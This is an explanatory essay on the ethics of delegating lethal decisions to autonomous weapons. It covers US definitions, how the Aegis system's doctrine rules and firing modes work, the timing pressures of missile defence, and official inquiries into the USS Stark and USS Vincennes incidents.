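# Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems and the Ethics of Delegating Lethal Decisions

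## What an autonomous weapon is and how an attack is broken into steps

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Examples include a missile battery in automatic mode and a drone that circles over a district until it finds a radar to dive on. States have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and much of the debate relies on the one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012.

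The ethical question is whether people may delegate the decision to use lethal force to a machine and, if so, which parts of it, against which targets and under what supervision. The question is partly empirical, because people and machines both make mistakes about what they are shooting at. But error rates could not settle whether it matters morally that a human being chose a particular death.

Militaries have delegated parts of the decision to attack to machines for more than eighty years. The earliest American example in Work (2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*) is the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943 and homed in on the sound of German submarines. Kamikaze raids in 1945, and later the threat of atomic attack on American cities, led the United States to automate parts of its air defence. SAGE,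 a continental network of radars and computers, came into use in the late 1950s, and in 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller version for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System. CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. The Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis followed in the 1980s, both with automatic modes for raids too large for human operators. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, was a loitering munition, a drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The Harpy's targets were radar transmitters. The armed drones made famous in the 2000s had less autonomy than the Harpy, because a remote crew flew them and chose each target. Armed drones have since begun to gain autonomy. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition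 that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The engagement sequence

An attack is a series of tasks, which soldiers call the engagement sequence or kill chain: detect, track, identify, decide, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result.

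In a hypothetical attack, the radar of a missile battery guarding an airfield picks up an echo 40 kilometres away. This step is detection. The computer uses further echoes to open a track, a running record of the object's position, height and speed. The object is flying towards the runway at 250 metres a second and will arrive in 160 seconds. The next step is identification. The battery transmits an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The lack of a reply suggests an enemy but doesn't prove it, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. The crew therefore also compares the track with flight plans and civil air routes. The officer in charge decides to attack. The crew assigns a launcher, fires at the moment that gives the best chance of a hit, and watches the radar to see whether the track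 disappears. If it doesn't, the crew repeats the steps in whatever time is left.

A machine can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people. The crew might let the computer do everything up to identification, then decide for themselves whether to fire. They might make that decision but let the computer choose the launcher and the timing. Or they might hand over the decision as well and keep only the power to call off a shot. SAGE divided the work in the first way. Its computers generated tracks and highlighted the defences within range, and operators gave the order to engage. Later, SAGE could also send updates directly to the firing units.

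Much of the pressure to delegate comes from a lack of time. If the object flies low and the radar first detects it at 10 kilometres, the crew has 40 seconds instead of 160, and each step a person performs uses some of that time. Distance adds to the pressure, because a torpedo under water or a missile beyond the horizon may have no usable link to the people who launched it and must then carry out the remaining steps alone.

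The American definitions depend on the difference between identifying an object, which means establishing what it is, and selecting it as a target, which means choosing it for attack. The two are easy to confuse. Software that labels a shape in a video as a tank has identified the object but has not selected it.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The current American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service matches these definitions to the popular phrases about a human in, on or out of "the loop" as follows.

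| US category | What the human does | Popular phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets, which is all the weapon is meant to engage | In the loop | A heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches it and can stop it | On the loop | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages | Out of the loop | Harpy |

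Supervised weapons, the middle row, are formally a subclass of autonomous weapons because they need no further input once they are running. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon selects it after being activated.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated as long as the operator keeps control of selecting targets. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. It may also supply terminal guidance, the onboard steering that takes a munition through the last part of its flight.

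The phrase "in the loop" is therefore misleading if it suggests that a person approves each strike just before it happens. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. One CBU-105 can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. Some readers of the American policy have concluded that such a weapon is not semi-autonomous because nobody picks the individual vehicles. Work answers that the definition allows an operator to select a group. He also uses the CBU-105 to argue against requiring that a human be able to intervene at every step. The submunitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising them would take 40 operators, one for each, and requiring this might lead commanders to return to unguided weapons that do more harm to bystanders.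 The example shows that constant supervision can be impractical, but it is weak evidence about weapons that search for an hour, since a person would have time to look.

Autonomous weapons have so far operated within narrow limits. According to Work, they compare what their sensors detect with a stored library of approved targets and do not attack if nothing matches, and their designers and users restrict the area and duration of the search. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission ran long. A data link to an operator would have reduced this concern, but it would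 have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

The department excludes mines from the directive, so CAPTOR does not officially count as an autonomous weapon, even though it selected its own targets while it lay on the seabed. The 2012 text used the words "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 text has only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not loosen the definition. The directive does not forbid any of the three categories. It requires that all of them allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than the "meaningful human control" that many critics want.

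### Fixed rules, trained models and software that advises

Artificial intelligence is not part of any of these definitions, so a weapon with very simple software can be fully autonomous and one with a sophisticated neural network can be semi-autonomous.

The older kind of automation runs on fixed rules written by an engineer or an officer. A rule might say that if a track is approaching, is faster than a set speed and gives no IFF reply, the system should treat it as hostile. Aegis works from stored rules of this type. CAPTOR's logic was just as simple, since it ignored surface ships and responded only to a particular kind of acoustic signature. People can read and debate such rules before a battle, and the same inputs always produce the same result. The rules fail when the inputs are false or when something happens that the writer did not foresee.

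A trained model, by contrast, learns to recognise objects from examples. Developers collect thousands of images with labels such as "tank" or "lorry", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the labels. Given a new image, the model returns a score for each label, perhaps 0.91 for tank and 0.06 for lorry. Somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the weapon treats the object as a tank. Lowering this threshold means the weapon misses fewer tanks but strikes more farm vehicles. Nobody wrote the rule that links the pixels to the score, and it can't simply be read off the model's numbers, so confidence in the model has to come from testing. A weapon can combine a trained model that labels objects with a fixed rule for what may happen to objects with a given label.

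Such models are narrow tools, unlike the large language models behind chatbots. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these policies at the Pentagon, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that software running on the weapon itself needs a small, well-bounded job. They say it is not yet clear what a language model would add there, and that using one would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon works.

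Language models and other large systems are more useful earlier in the process, in software that only advises. A decision-support system ranks or proposes targets, a human formally approves the attack, and a separate weapon carries it out. US Central Command uses one such system, the Maven Smart System. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it is not a weapon system, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would instead treat the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

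Both definitions have merit. If "weapon" meant every program that contributes to a strike, it would soon include maps and databases. But the American categories depend on who selects the target, and if an officer approves a long list of machine proposals in a few seconds each, the software has done most of the selecting, whatever the paperwork shows. The narrower definition is sound only to the extent that the approval is a real decision, which has to be determined case by case.

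### Why use matters as well as capability

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out the mission by itself. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to strike, which puts a human in the loop. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, concludes from this that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in its users' choice to let it act. The directive likewise defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that people *intend* to engage only what an operator has selected. For homing missiles that lock on after launch, the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected target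 is in view when the seeker switches on.

In an invented case adapted from one in the same article, a reconnaissance drone films ten enemy tanks drawn up together in a field. A commander orders an attack on them, and a crew launches a loitering munition with a model trained to recognise that type of tank. The department gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so at launch the munition is semi-autonomous. When it arrives, twenty minutes after the sighting, the field is empty because the tanks have scattered to find cover.

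Suppose the munition starts to search. Its model can recognise a type of tank, but it cannot tell from camera images which formation a tank belongs to. Any tank of the right type will match, including one from a different unit or one whose crew is trying to surrender. Just Security treats the status of such a search as uncertain, but the directive's wording fairly strongly suggests that the munition is now an autonomous weapon, because it expressly excludes "a particular model of tank" as a specific target group. The munition would have become one in mid-flight, with no change to its hardware, its software or the commander's order.

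The commander also limited the area, but how much that helps depends on the area's size. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the field after twenty minutes, which gives a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That is nearly twice the LOCAAS search box. If the commander had confined the munition to the field and the nearest line of trees, there would probably be few other tanks there, and the claim that it was still attacking the chosen group would be much stronger. The directive gives no figure for how tightly bounded a group has to be.

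The munition could also break off its attack. The department requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to either stop or get new input from an operator. With a working radio link, an operator could look at the new picture and select a target again, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous. Jamming removes that option, and it is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy.

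Work would probably be less troubled by the case. In his view, a person who deliberately decides to make a lawful attack has already exercised the required judgment, and the weapon may complete the sequence alone if it stays within its authorised bounds. Those bounds then matter more than whether the weapon is classed as autonomous. That seems ethically right, because the danger to a tank crew or a bystander does not depend on what the Pentagon calls the munition. The category still has practical effects, because many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not.

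These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, with annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 definitions still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

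## How the Aegis combat system decides to fire

Aegis is a system of radars, computers and missile launchers that defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and the ships around them, against air attack. The Navy designed it during the Cold War because Soviet ships and bombers might launch many missiles at an aircraft carrier almost at once. In older defences, crews coordinated sensors and weapons by hand. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that this was no longer possible with radar-directed missiles, because only a computer could do the continuous calculations that link radar and missile. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis ballistic missile defence programme at the Missile Defense Agency, said fast reaction was one of the system's founding principles. The first Aegis ship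 entered service in 1983, and about 90 American ships had the system by 2021.

According to *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), engineers divide a ship's defence into "detect", "control" and "engage". On an Aegis ship, the SPY radar does most of the detecting. A computer element called Command and Decision maintains the tracks, helps identify them and compares them with the captain's rules for opening fire. The Weapon Control System then calculates when to launch and where the interceptor should meet its target.

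Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an Aegis destroyer 5 metres above the waves at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound.

### From radar echo to track

The SPY radar steers its beams electronically from fixed panels, so there is no delay while an antenna turns. It can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

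A single echo is weak evidence of a target, because waves, rain and land also reflect radar. The computer has to find several echoes that fit the path of one moving object. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes how engineers handled the same problem on aircraft carriers, which use a different defensive system from Aegis. Many surveillance radars start tracking an object after four matching echoes in seven scans. If a radar scans each patch of sea every four seconds, collecting four echoes takes at least 12 seconds. Accepting fewer echoes saves time but creates more false tracks.

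Stray echoes can also attach themselves to a track. The chance that at least one falls by accident where the computer expects the next echo is

P = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

where A is the size of the window in which the computer looks, G is the size of the whole defended region and N is the number of stray echoes in each scan. If the window covers one ten-thousandth of the region, 200 stray echoes give a chance of about 2 per cent, and 2,000 give about 18 per cent. Bad weather or a nearby coast can therefore make the same software much less reliable.

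A false track takes up some of an operator's attention, but an automatic weapon may fire at it. Thomas and colleagues concluded that automatic self-defence must average "many, many years" between false engagements. The carrier system scores the quality of each track and delays automatic fire until the score is high enough. It can open a track on a very threatening object after only one to three echoes by using the Doppler shift, the change in radio frequency that reveals an object's speed.

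Bath explains that the computer smooths the track because each measurement contains some error. Heavy smoothing gives a steady prediction of where a missile will be in 20 seconds if it does not turn. Light smoothing follows turns better but makes the track jump about. Most combat systems do both, using the heavily smoothed track to plan the interception and the lightly smoothed track to point a radar beam at the target.

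### Identification

The ship is now tracking the missile but still has to identify it. IFF helps mainly to rule things out. A missile sends no reply, whereas airliners answer with standard civilian codes and friendly military aircraft can also send an encrypted reply.

The crew has other clues, which Calfee (2003) built into the training simulation described in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*. Calfee, a Navy lieutenant, interviewed Aegis training experts and modelled the officers who classify aircraft. The simulated officers add up points for each clue. An object scores 405 if it is very low (100 points), very fast (100), approaching (50) and of unknown origin (80), sends no encrypted IFF reply (50) and does not answer radio warnings (25). The simulated officers call this object neutral at the two lower threat levels and suspect at the highest,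 where another 45 points would make them call it hostile. If the ship detects a hostile fire-control radar, that adds 800 points, enough for them to call the object hostile at any threat level.

The weights are illustrative because Calfee avoided classified data. But the example shows that identification depends partly on what the crew expects, and a crew that expects an attack needs less evidence to conclude that one has begun.

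### Doctrine statements

Doctrine statements are the stored if-then rules that govern Aegis. Some do not involve weapons. Calfee describes rules that send IFF queries automatically, label probable airliners by their height, speed and course, or remove clutter from the screens. Others, called weapons doctrine, prepare or carry out an attack.

An invented weapons statement might read:

- IF the track is airborne and closing on the ship
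- AND its speed is above 250 metres a second
- AND its height is below 60 metres
- AND its bearing from the ship is between 040 and 130 degrees
- AND its range is less than 25 kilometres
- AND it has given no valid IFF reply in any mode
- THEN fire two Standard Missiles without waiting for an operator.

If the cruise missile approaches on a bearing of 085 degrees, it meets every condition as soon as it comes within 25 kilometres. An airliner at 10,000 metres does not meet the height condition, even if its transponder is broken. The bearing limits protect friendly aircraft on the other side of the ship, where the carrier might be.

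The rule can still select a friendly aircraft or miss a hostile one. A friendly fighter with a dead transponder would meet all the conditions if it flew home low and fast through the wrong sector, while a hostile drone at 50 metres a second would be too slow to meet them. The officers could lower the minimum speed to 40 metres a second to catch the drone, but then the ship's own helicopter, returning at 70, would be excluded only by its IFF reply.

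### The modes and the firing key

Published accounts of the Aegis modes differ. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for *Army of None* (2018) and describes four settings, most of which he timed in a simulator.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to fire in the demonstration |
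|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Prepare the shot and fire | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Finish preparing and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Fire | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing, but can intervene | A few heartbeats |

Navy documents support Scharre's version better. Calfee uses the names Auto-Standard Missile and Auto-Special, and explains that weapons doctrine either readies the missiles for someone to press the Fire button or completes the engagement itself. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, requires them to cover manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. Singer's fourth mode, "Casualty", is harder to match. In Navy usage the word means damaged or faulty equipment, and the specification lists casualties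 separately from modes, so Singer's mode is more likely a fallback for a damaged system than a setting a captain would choose. However, the specification covers ship combat systems in general, and mode names may have changed between software versions.

A captain can also use different settings at the same time, such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft. Under the American directive, Aegis is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon only against the targets that an Auto-Special rule covers.

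A separate control, the fire inhibit switch, can block every shot. The tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence for the captain, turns a key from red to green to allow firing. When the key is at red, no voltage can reach the missiles. Scharre saw the officer keep the key at red while Auto-Special was active, turn it to green on command and turn it back after the missile had launched. In another demonstration, Aegis fired a simulated missile and the crew destroyed it in flight.

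These safeguards would be weaker in a large attack. The key would have to stay at green, because turning it to red would stop the ship from defending itself against any target. The abort button works only if somebody notices the mistake while the interceptor is still flying, and a missile that averages 800 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in about six seconds.

Most human control comes earlier. A board of officers and senior sailors starts writing the doctrine months before a deployment, and the captain approves it. On arrival in a region, the crew tests the rules against real air traffic with the switch at red, to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, or delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he had sailed for months in the Persian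 Gulf with no weapons doctrine active.

Scharre argues from this that Aegis automation carries out the captain's intentions, whereas the Army's Patriot crews in 2003 depended on rules that designers had written years before. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the conditions for meaningful oversight of military AI in general are largely fixed once a system is in service. Both points apply to Aegis, because a captain can change a speed limit from 250 to 200 metres a second but cannot redesign the software that decides which echoes form a track. Even a rule that matches the captain's intentions exactly may therefore be applied to a false track.

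### Launch, illumination and assessment

Once a person orders an engagement or a rule triggers one, the ship must choose a weapon. The computer works out which weapons could stop the missile, how many remain and when each could reach it. While the chosen interceptor is still in its launcher, the computer gives it a shared clock and set of coordinates so that it can interpret the updated target data the ship sends by radio after launch.

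Many Standard Missiles need the ship's help to find the target in the final seconds. The ship points a narrow radar beam at the incoming missile, and the interceptor homes on the reflection. Cruisers have four of these radars, called illuminators, and destroyers have three, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a 2021 War Zone interview with Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software. Illuminators are therefore scarce in a large raid, and a computer can schedule them much faster than a person. The SM-6 and the newest Sea Sparrow missiles carry their own radars and depend less on illuminators.

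The last step is to assess the result. Confirming a hit saves the missiles the ship would have used for another attempt, but mistaking a damaged incoming missile for wreckage while it is still flying may cause the ship to lose its last chance to fire. In Calfee's simulation, the cruiser fires two missiles at a target and then two more if both miss.

### How much time there is

The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. For a radar at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂, both in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the missile appears is about

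d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

With an antenna 16 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, d = 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 kilometres. Suppose that an interceptor averaging 800 metres a second must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship.

| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 89 s | 30 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 71 s | 24 s |
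| Interceptor's flight to that point | 6 s | 6 s |
| Time left for every earlier step | 65 s | 18 s |

The calculation assumes normal atmospheric conditions, detection the instant the missile crosses the horizon, straight flight at constant speed and no launcher delay. Most real departures from these assumptions would shorten the available time. For example, clutter from land, sea and rain can reduce the detection range, according to an article from the naval forum CIMSEC. Data from other sensors would lengthen the time. Druggan said that ships with newer software can use another platform's radar data to fire at missiles beyond their own horizon. Every extra 10 kilometres of detection range adds about 34 seconds against the slower missile and 12 against the faster one.

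By Scharre's demonstration times, a manual shot takes just under a minute, which would stop the slower missile with a few seconds to spare but would be far too late against the faster one. Semi-Auto might be quick enough for the faster missile, and Auto-Special would be. The demonstration crew knew a target was coming and had only one to deal with, so a surprised crew would probably be slower.

A quick decision also allows more attempts. Suppose assessing each shot and launching again takes five seconds. If the ship first fires 20 seconds after detection, it can try to hit the slower missile at about 14.6, 9.7 and 6 kilometres. If it waits 60 seconds, it gets one attempt, at about 6 kilometres. Against the faster missile, the ship gets at most one attempt outside 5 kilometres, even if it fires immediately, so the speed of the decision determines whether it shoots at all.

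Bath gives a formula for what extra attempts are worth. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the ship gets L attempts at each of T missiles, the chance of stopping them all is

[1 − (1 − p)^L]^T

Calfee's simulation uses a success rate of 0.7 for each interceptor. Against five missiles, the chance of stopping all of them is 17 per cent with one attempt at each, 62 per cent with two and 87 per cent with three. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if the ship repeats the same method, since jamming that defeats the first interceptor may also defeat the third. Bath therefore recommends layers that use different technologies, such as missiles, guns and electronic jamming.

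This is the best argument for letting Aegis fire automatically. A crew that insists on approving each shot may lose the ship and fail to protect everyone it was escorting. The calculation gives much weaker support for firing automatically at slow or distant objects, because they leave time for a human to decide. The formula also assumes that all five tracks are enemy missiles. If one is an airliner, extra attempts to shoot it down make it more likely to be destroyed.

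Calabrese said that Aegis could in theory always have operated fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. He expected them to rely increasingly on "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless somebody stops it. Lockheed Martin has a commercial interest in that view, but the figures for fast missiles support it. With 18 seconds in total, a person could do little more than veto the system's decision, and would have little time to find a reason to do so.

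### Phalanx, the last-ditch gun

If the missile gets through, many ships have another automatic weapon called Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and fire-control system. Calfee says it fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Its settings run from manual to fully automatic. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) explains that the software follows fixed rules and that an operator can switch it on when too many missiles are arriving.

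In Calfee's simulation, the gun has a range of one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) and a 50 per cent chance of a hit. The slower missile crosses that distance in 6.4 seconds and the faster one in 2.2. At its highest rate, the gun could fire about 480 rounds at the slower missile and 160 at the faster one. Nobody could identify the target, consider the alternatives and give an order in that time, so people have to decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic.

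Phalanx has much less information about its targets than Aegis, but also much less opportunity to hit the wrong thing. An Aegis missile can destroy an aircraft many kilometres away that poses no danger to the ship. The short range of Phalanx confines most of the risk to objects already very close. American policy exempts ship defences of this kind from the senior review that many other autonomous weapons need.

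### Interceptions in the Red Sea

Aegis ships have fought repeatedly since October 2023, when the destroyer USS Carney shot down cruise missiles and drones that Houthi forces had launched from Yemen. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, commander of US naval surface forces, said ships in the Red Sea campaign had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from their main guns. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile about a mile away. At 290 metres a second, the missile would have been about six seconds from impact.

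The campaign is better evidence than any test range that Aegis ships can stop real missiles and drones over many months. But the counts of missiles fired do not separate shots that an operator ordered from shots that a doctrine statement triggered, so the campaign is weak evidence about delegation. The counts also do not show mistakes, such as the cruiser USS Gettysburg shooting down an American fighter in December 2024.

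### Machine learning in Aegis

In *The shield of the fleet*, a June article from the Navy's Dahlgren engineering centre, Watermolen (2025) wrote that AI and machine learning "now accelerate radar processing" in Aegis by filtering out environmental noise. Watermolen describes this as especially useful against cheap drones, which can be unpredictable and hard to target, but does not name the software version or give an error rate.

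The filter runs well before the decision to fire, but it affects every later step. If it discards a real drone as noise, no doctrine statement can apply to that drone. If it passes noise as an object, the system may build a false track. Unlike a doctrine statement, the filter is a trained model, so officers can judge it only by testing.

Other functions were among the contractor's plans. In 2021 Calabrese described algorithms that would show operators the probabilities or reasons behind a recommendation, and software to coordinate sensors and pair weapons with targets. In 2020 Bath listed new weapon-scheduling algorithms among the options for future versions. Such functions can be highly automated without machine learning. In Bath's account of the engagement decision, the computer compares a track with written doctrine, and in Watermolen's, operators choose the weapon. Neither account describes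 a trained model that decides whether to fire.

### Crews under stress

Engineers have much less to go on when they describe an Aegis crew than when they specify how quickly its computer must respond. Calfee needed figures for how experience, tiredness and temperament affect the crew, but could not find suitable experimental data and settled most of them by asking experts. In the simulation, a newly trained sailor performs a task correctly 70 per cent of the time and an expert 90 per cent. Exhaustion lowers either figure by 20 percentage points. A cautious officer may spend up to 30 seconds classifying an aircraft and an aggressive one up to 15. Nobody can tell from the simulation whether these guesses are right, but if they are roughly right, the cautious officer could use up all 18 seconds available against a fast missile before reaching a conclusion.

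Druggan said that Aegis needs to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of failure in a six-month deployment. A system could meet that reliability standard and still fire at the wrong aircraft, or present the right information in a way that a frightened crew misreads. In its 2014 report, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was still asking the Navy to develop an end-to-end simulation of the combat system.

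Crews arriving in a new region test the system with the radar on, the doctrine active and the weapons disabled, which is the most realistic check Scharre describes. Even this tests the rules only against peacetime traffic. Scharre points out that an enemy will look for weaknesses in predictable rules, and that a battle combines events a crew has never faced together. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting gunboats in July 1988 when it mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

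## What accident investigations found

When an air-defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft or fails to shoot at a missile, investigators can often reconstruct to the second what the equipment displayed, what the crew thought it meant and who released the weapon. Official inquiries into five such incidents cover some of the systems described so far, and in the earliest incident the crew did not fire.

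### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of the inquiry's report under the Freedom of Information Act, with the opinions blacked out but many of the findings of fact intact.

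An American radar aircraft was following the Mirage, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* puts the first alert to the frigate Stark at 8 pm, more than an hour before the missiles hit. Another American ship relayed the fighter's position every few minutes and described its route as a "ship attack profile". Stark's captain told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. Staff officers had briefed the captain that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely, but that an Iraqi pilot might well fire at a ship indiscriminately.

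The officers on watch expected the fighter to fly past. At 9.03, when it was 43 nautical miles (80 kilometres) away, a sailor asked to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. At 9.05 the fighter turned towards the ship, but nobody in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, noticed. The pilot fired the first missile at about 9.07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and at first reported it as a vessel. The tactical action officer had by now seen the change of course and sent an ensign to the weapons console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up. The first missile hit at 9.09 and the second about half a minute later.

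Stark's automatic gun, a Phalanx, stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had left for the toilet at 8.50 and not come back. The crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used the system properly.

The attack on the Stark is the standard example of the danger of keeping automatic defences switched off. It is strong evidence against leaving every defence idle, but weaker evidence for letting a machine decide alone. A gun in automatic mode can fire without anyone noticing a fighter's turn or vacating a chair, but it is uncertain whether the gun would have saved the ship. The missiles came in about 30 degrees off the port bow, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The gun had also been failing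 a test intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. An alert crew might have saved the ship by operating its defences manually, since four minutes passed between the fighter's turn and the first hit.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

After the attack on USS Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf and stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

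The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Aegis had taped its data and most of the crew's button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare the recordings with what people remembered. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner. One of its two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment across the combat information centre.

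| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What people in Vincennes did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | Reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
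| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Sent more warnings; the captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Began, late in this minute, to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Between 12 and 10 miles, above 12,000 feet, climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hit |

The label in the first row came from a standing order that told operators to treat every track originating in Iran as an assumed enemy. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, later had the order corrected. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule, but the plane had left 27 minutes after any scheduled departure, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

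The F-14 report came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, as the airliner did throughout. Mode II is military, and American intelligence associated one Mode II code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor's set accepted replies only from a window at a chosen distance, and the window did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor placed it over Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The supervisor briefly saw code 1100 and announced an F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Fogarty attributed the code to a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose signal he believed unusual atmospheric conditions had carried to the ship. The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

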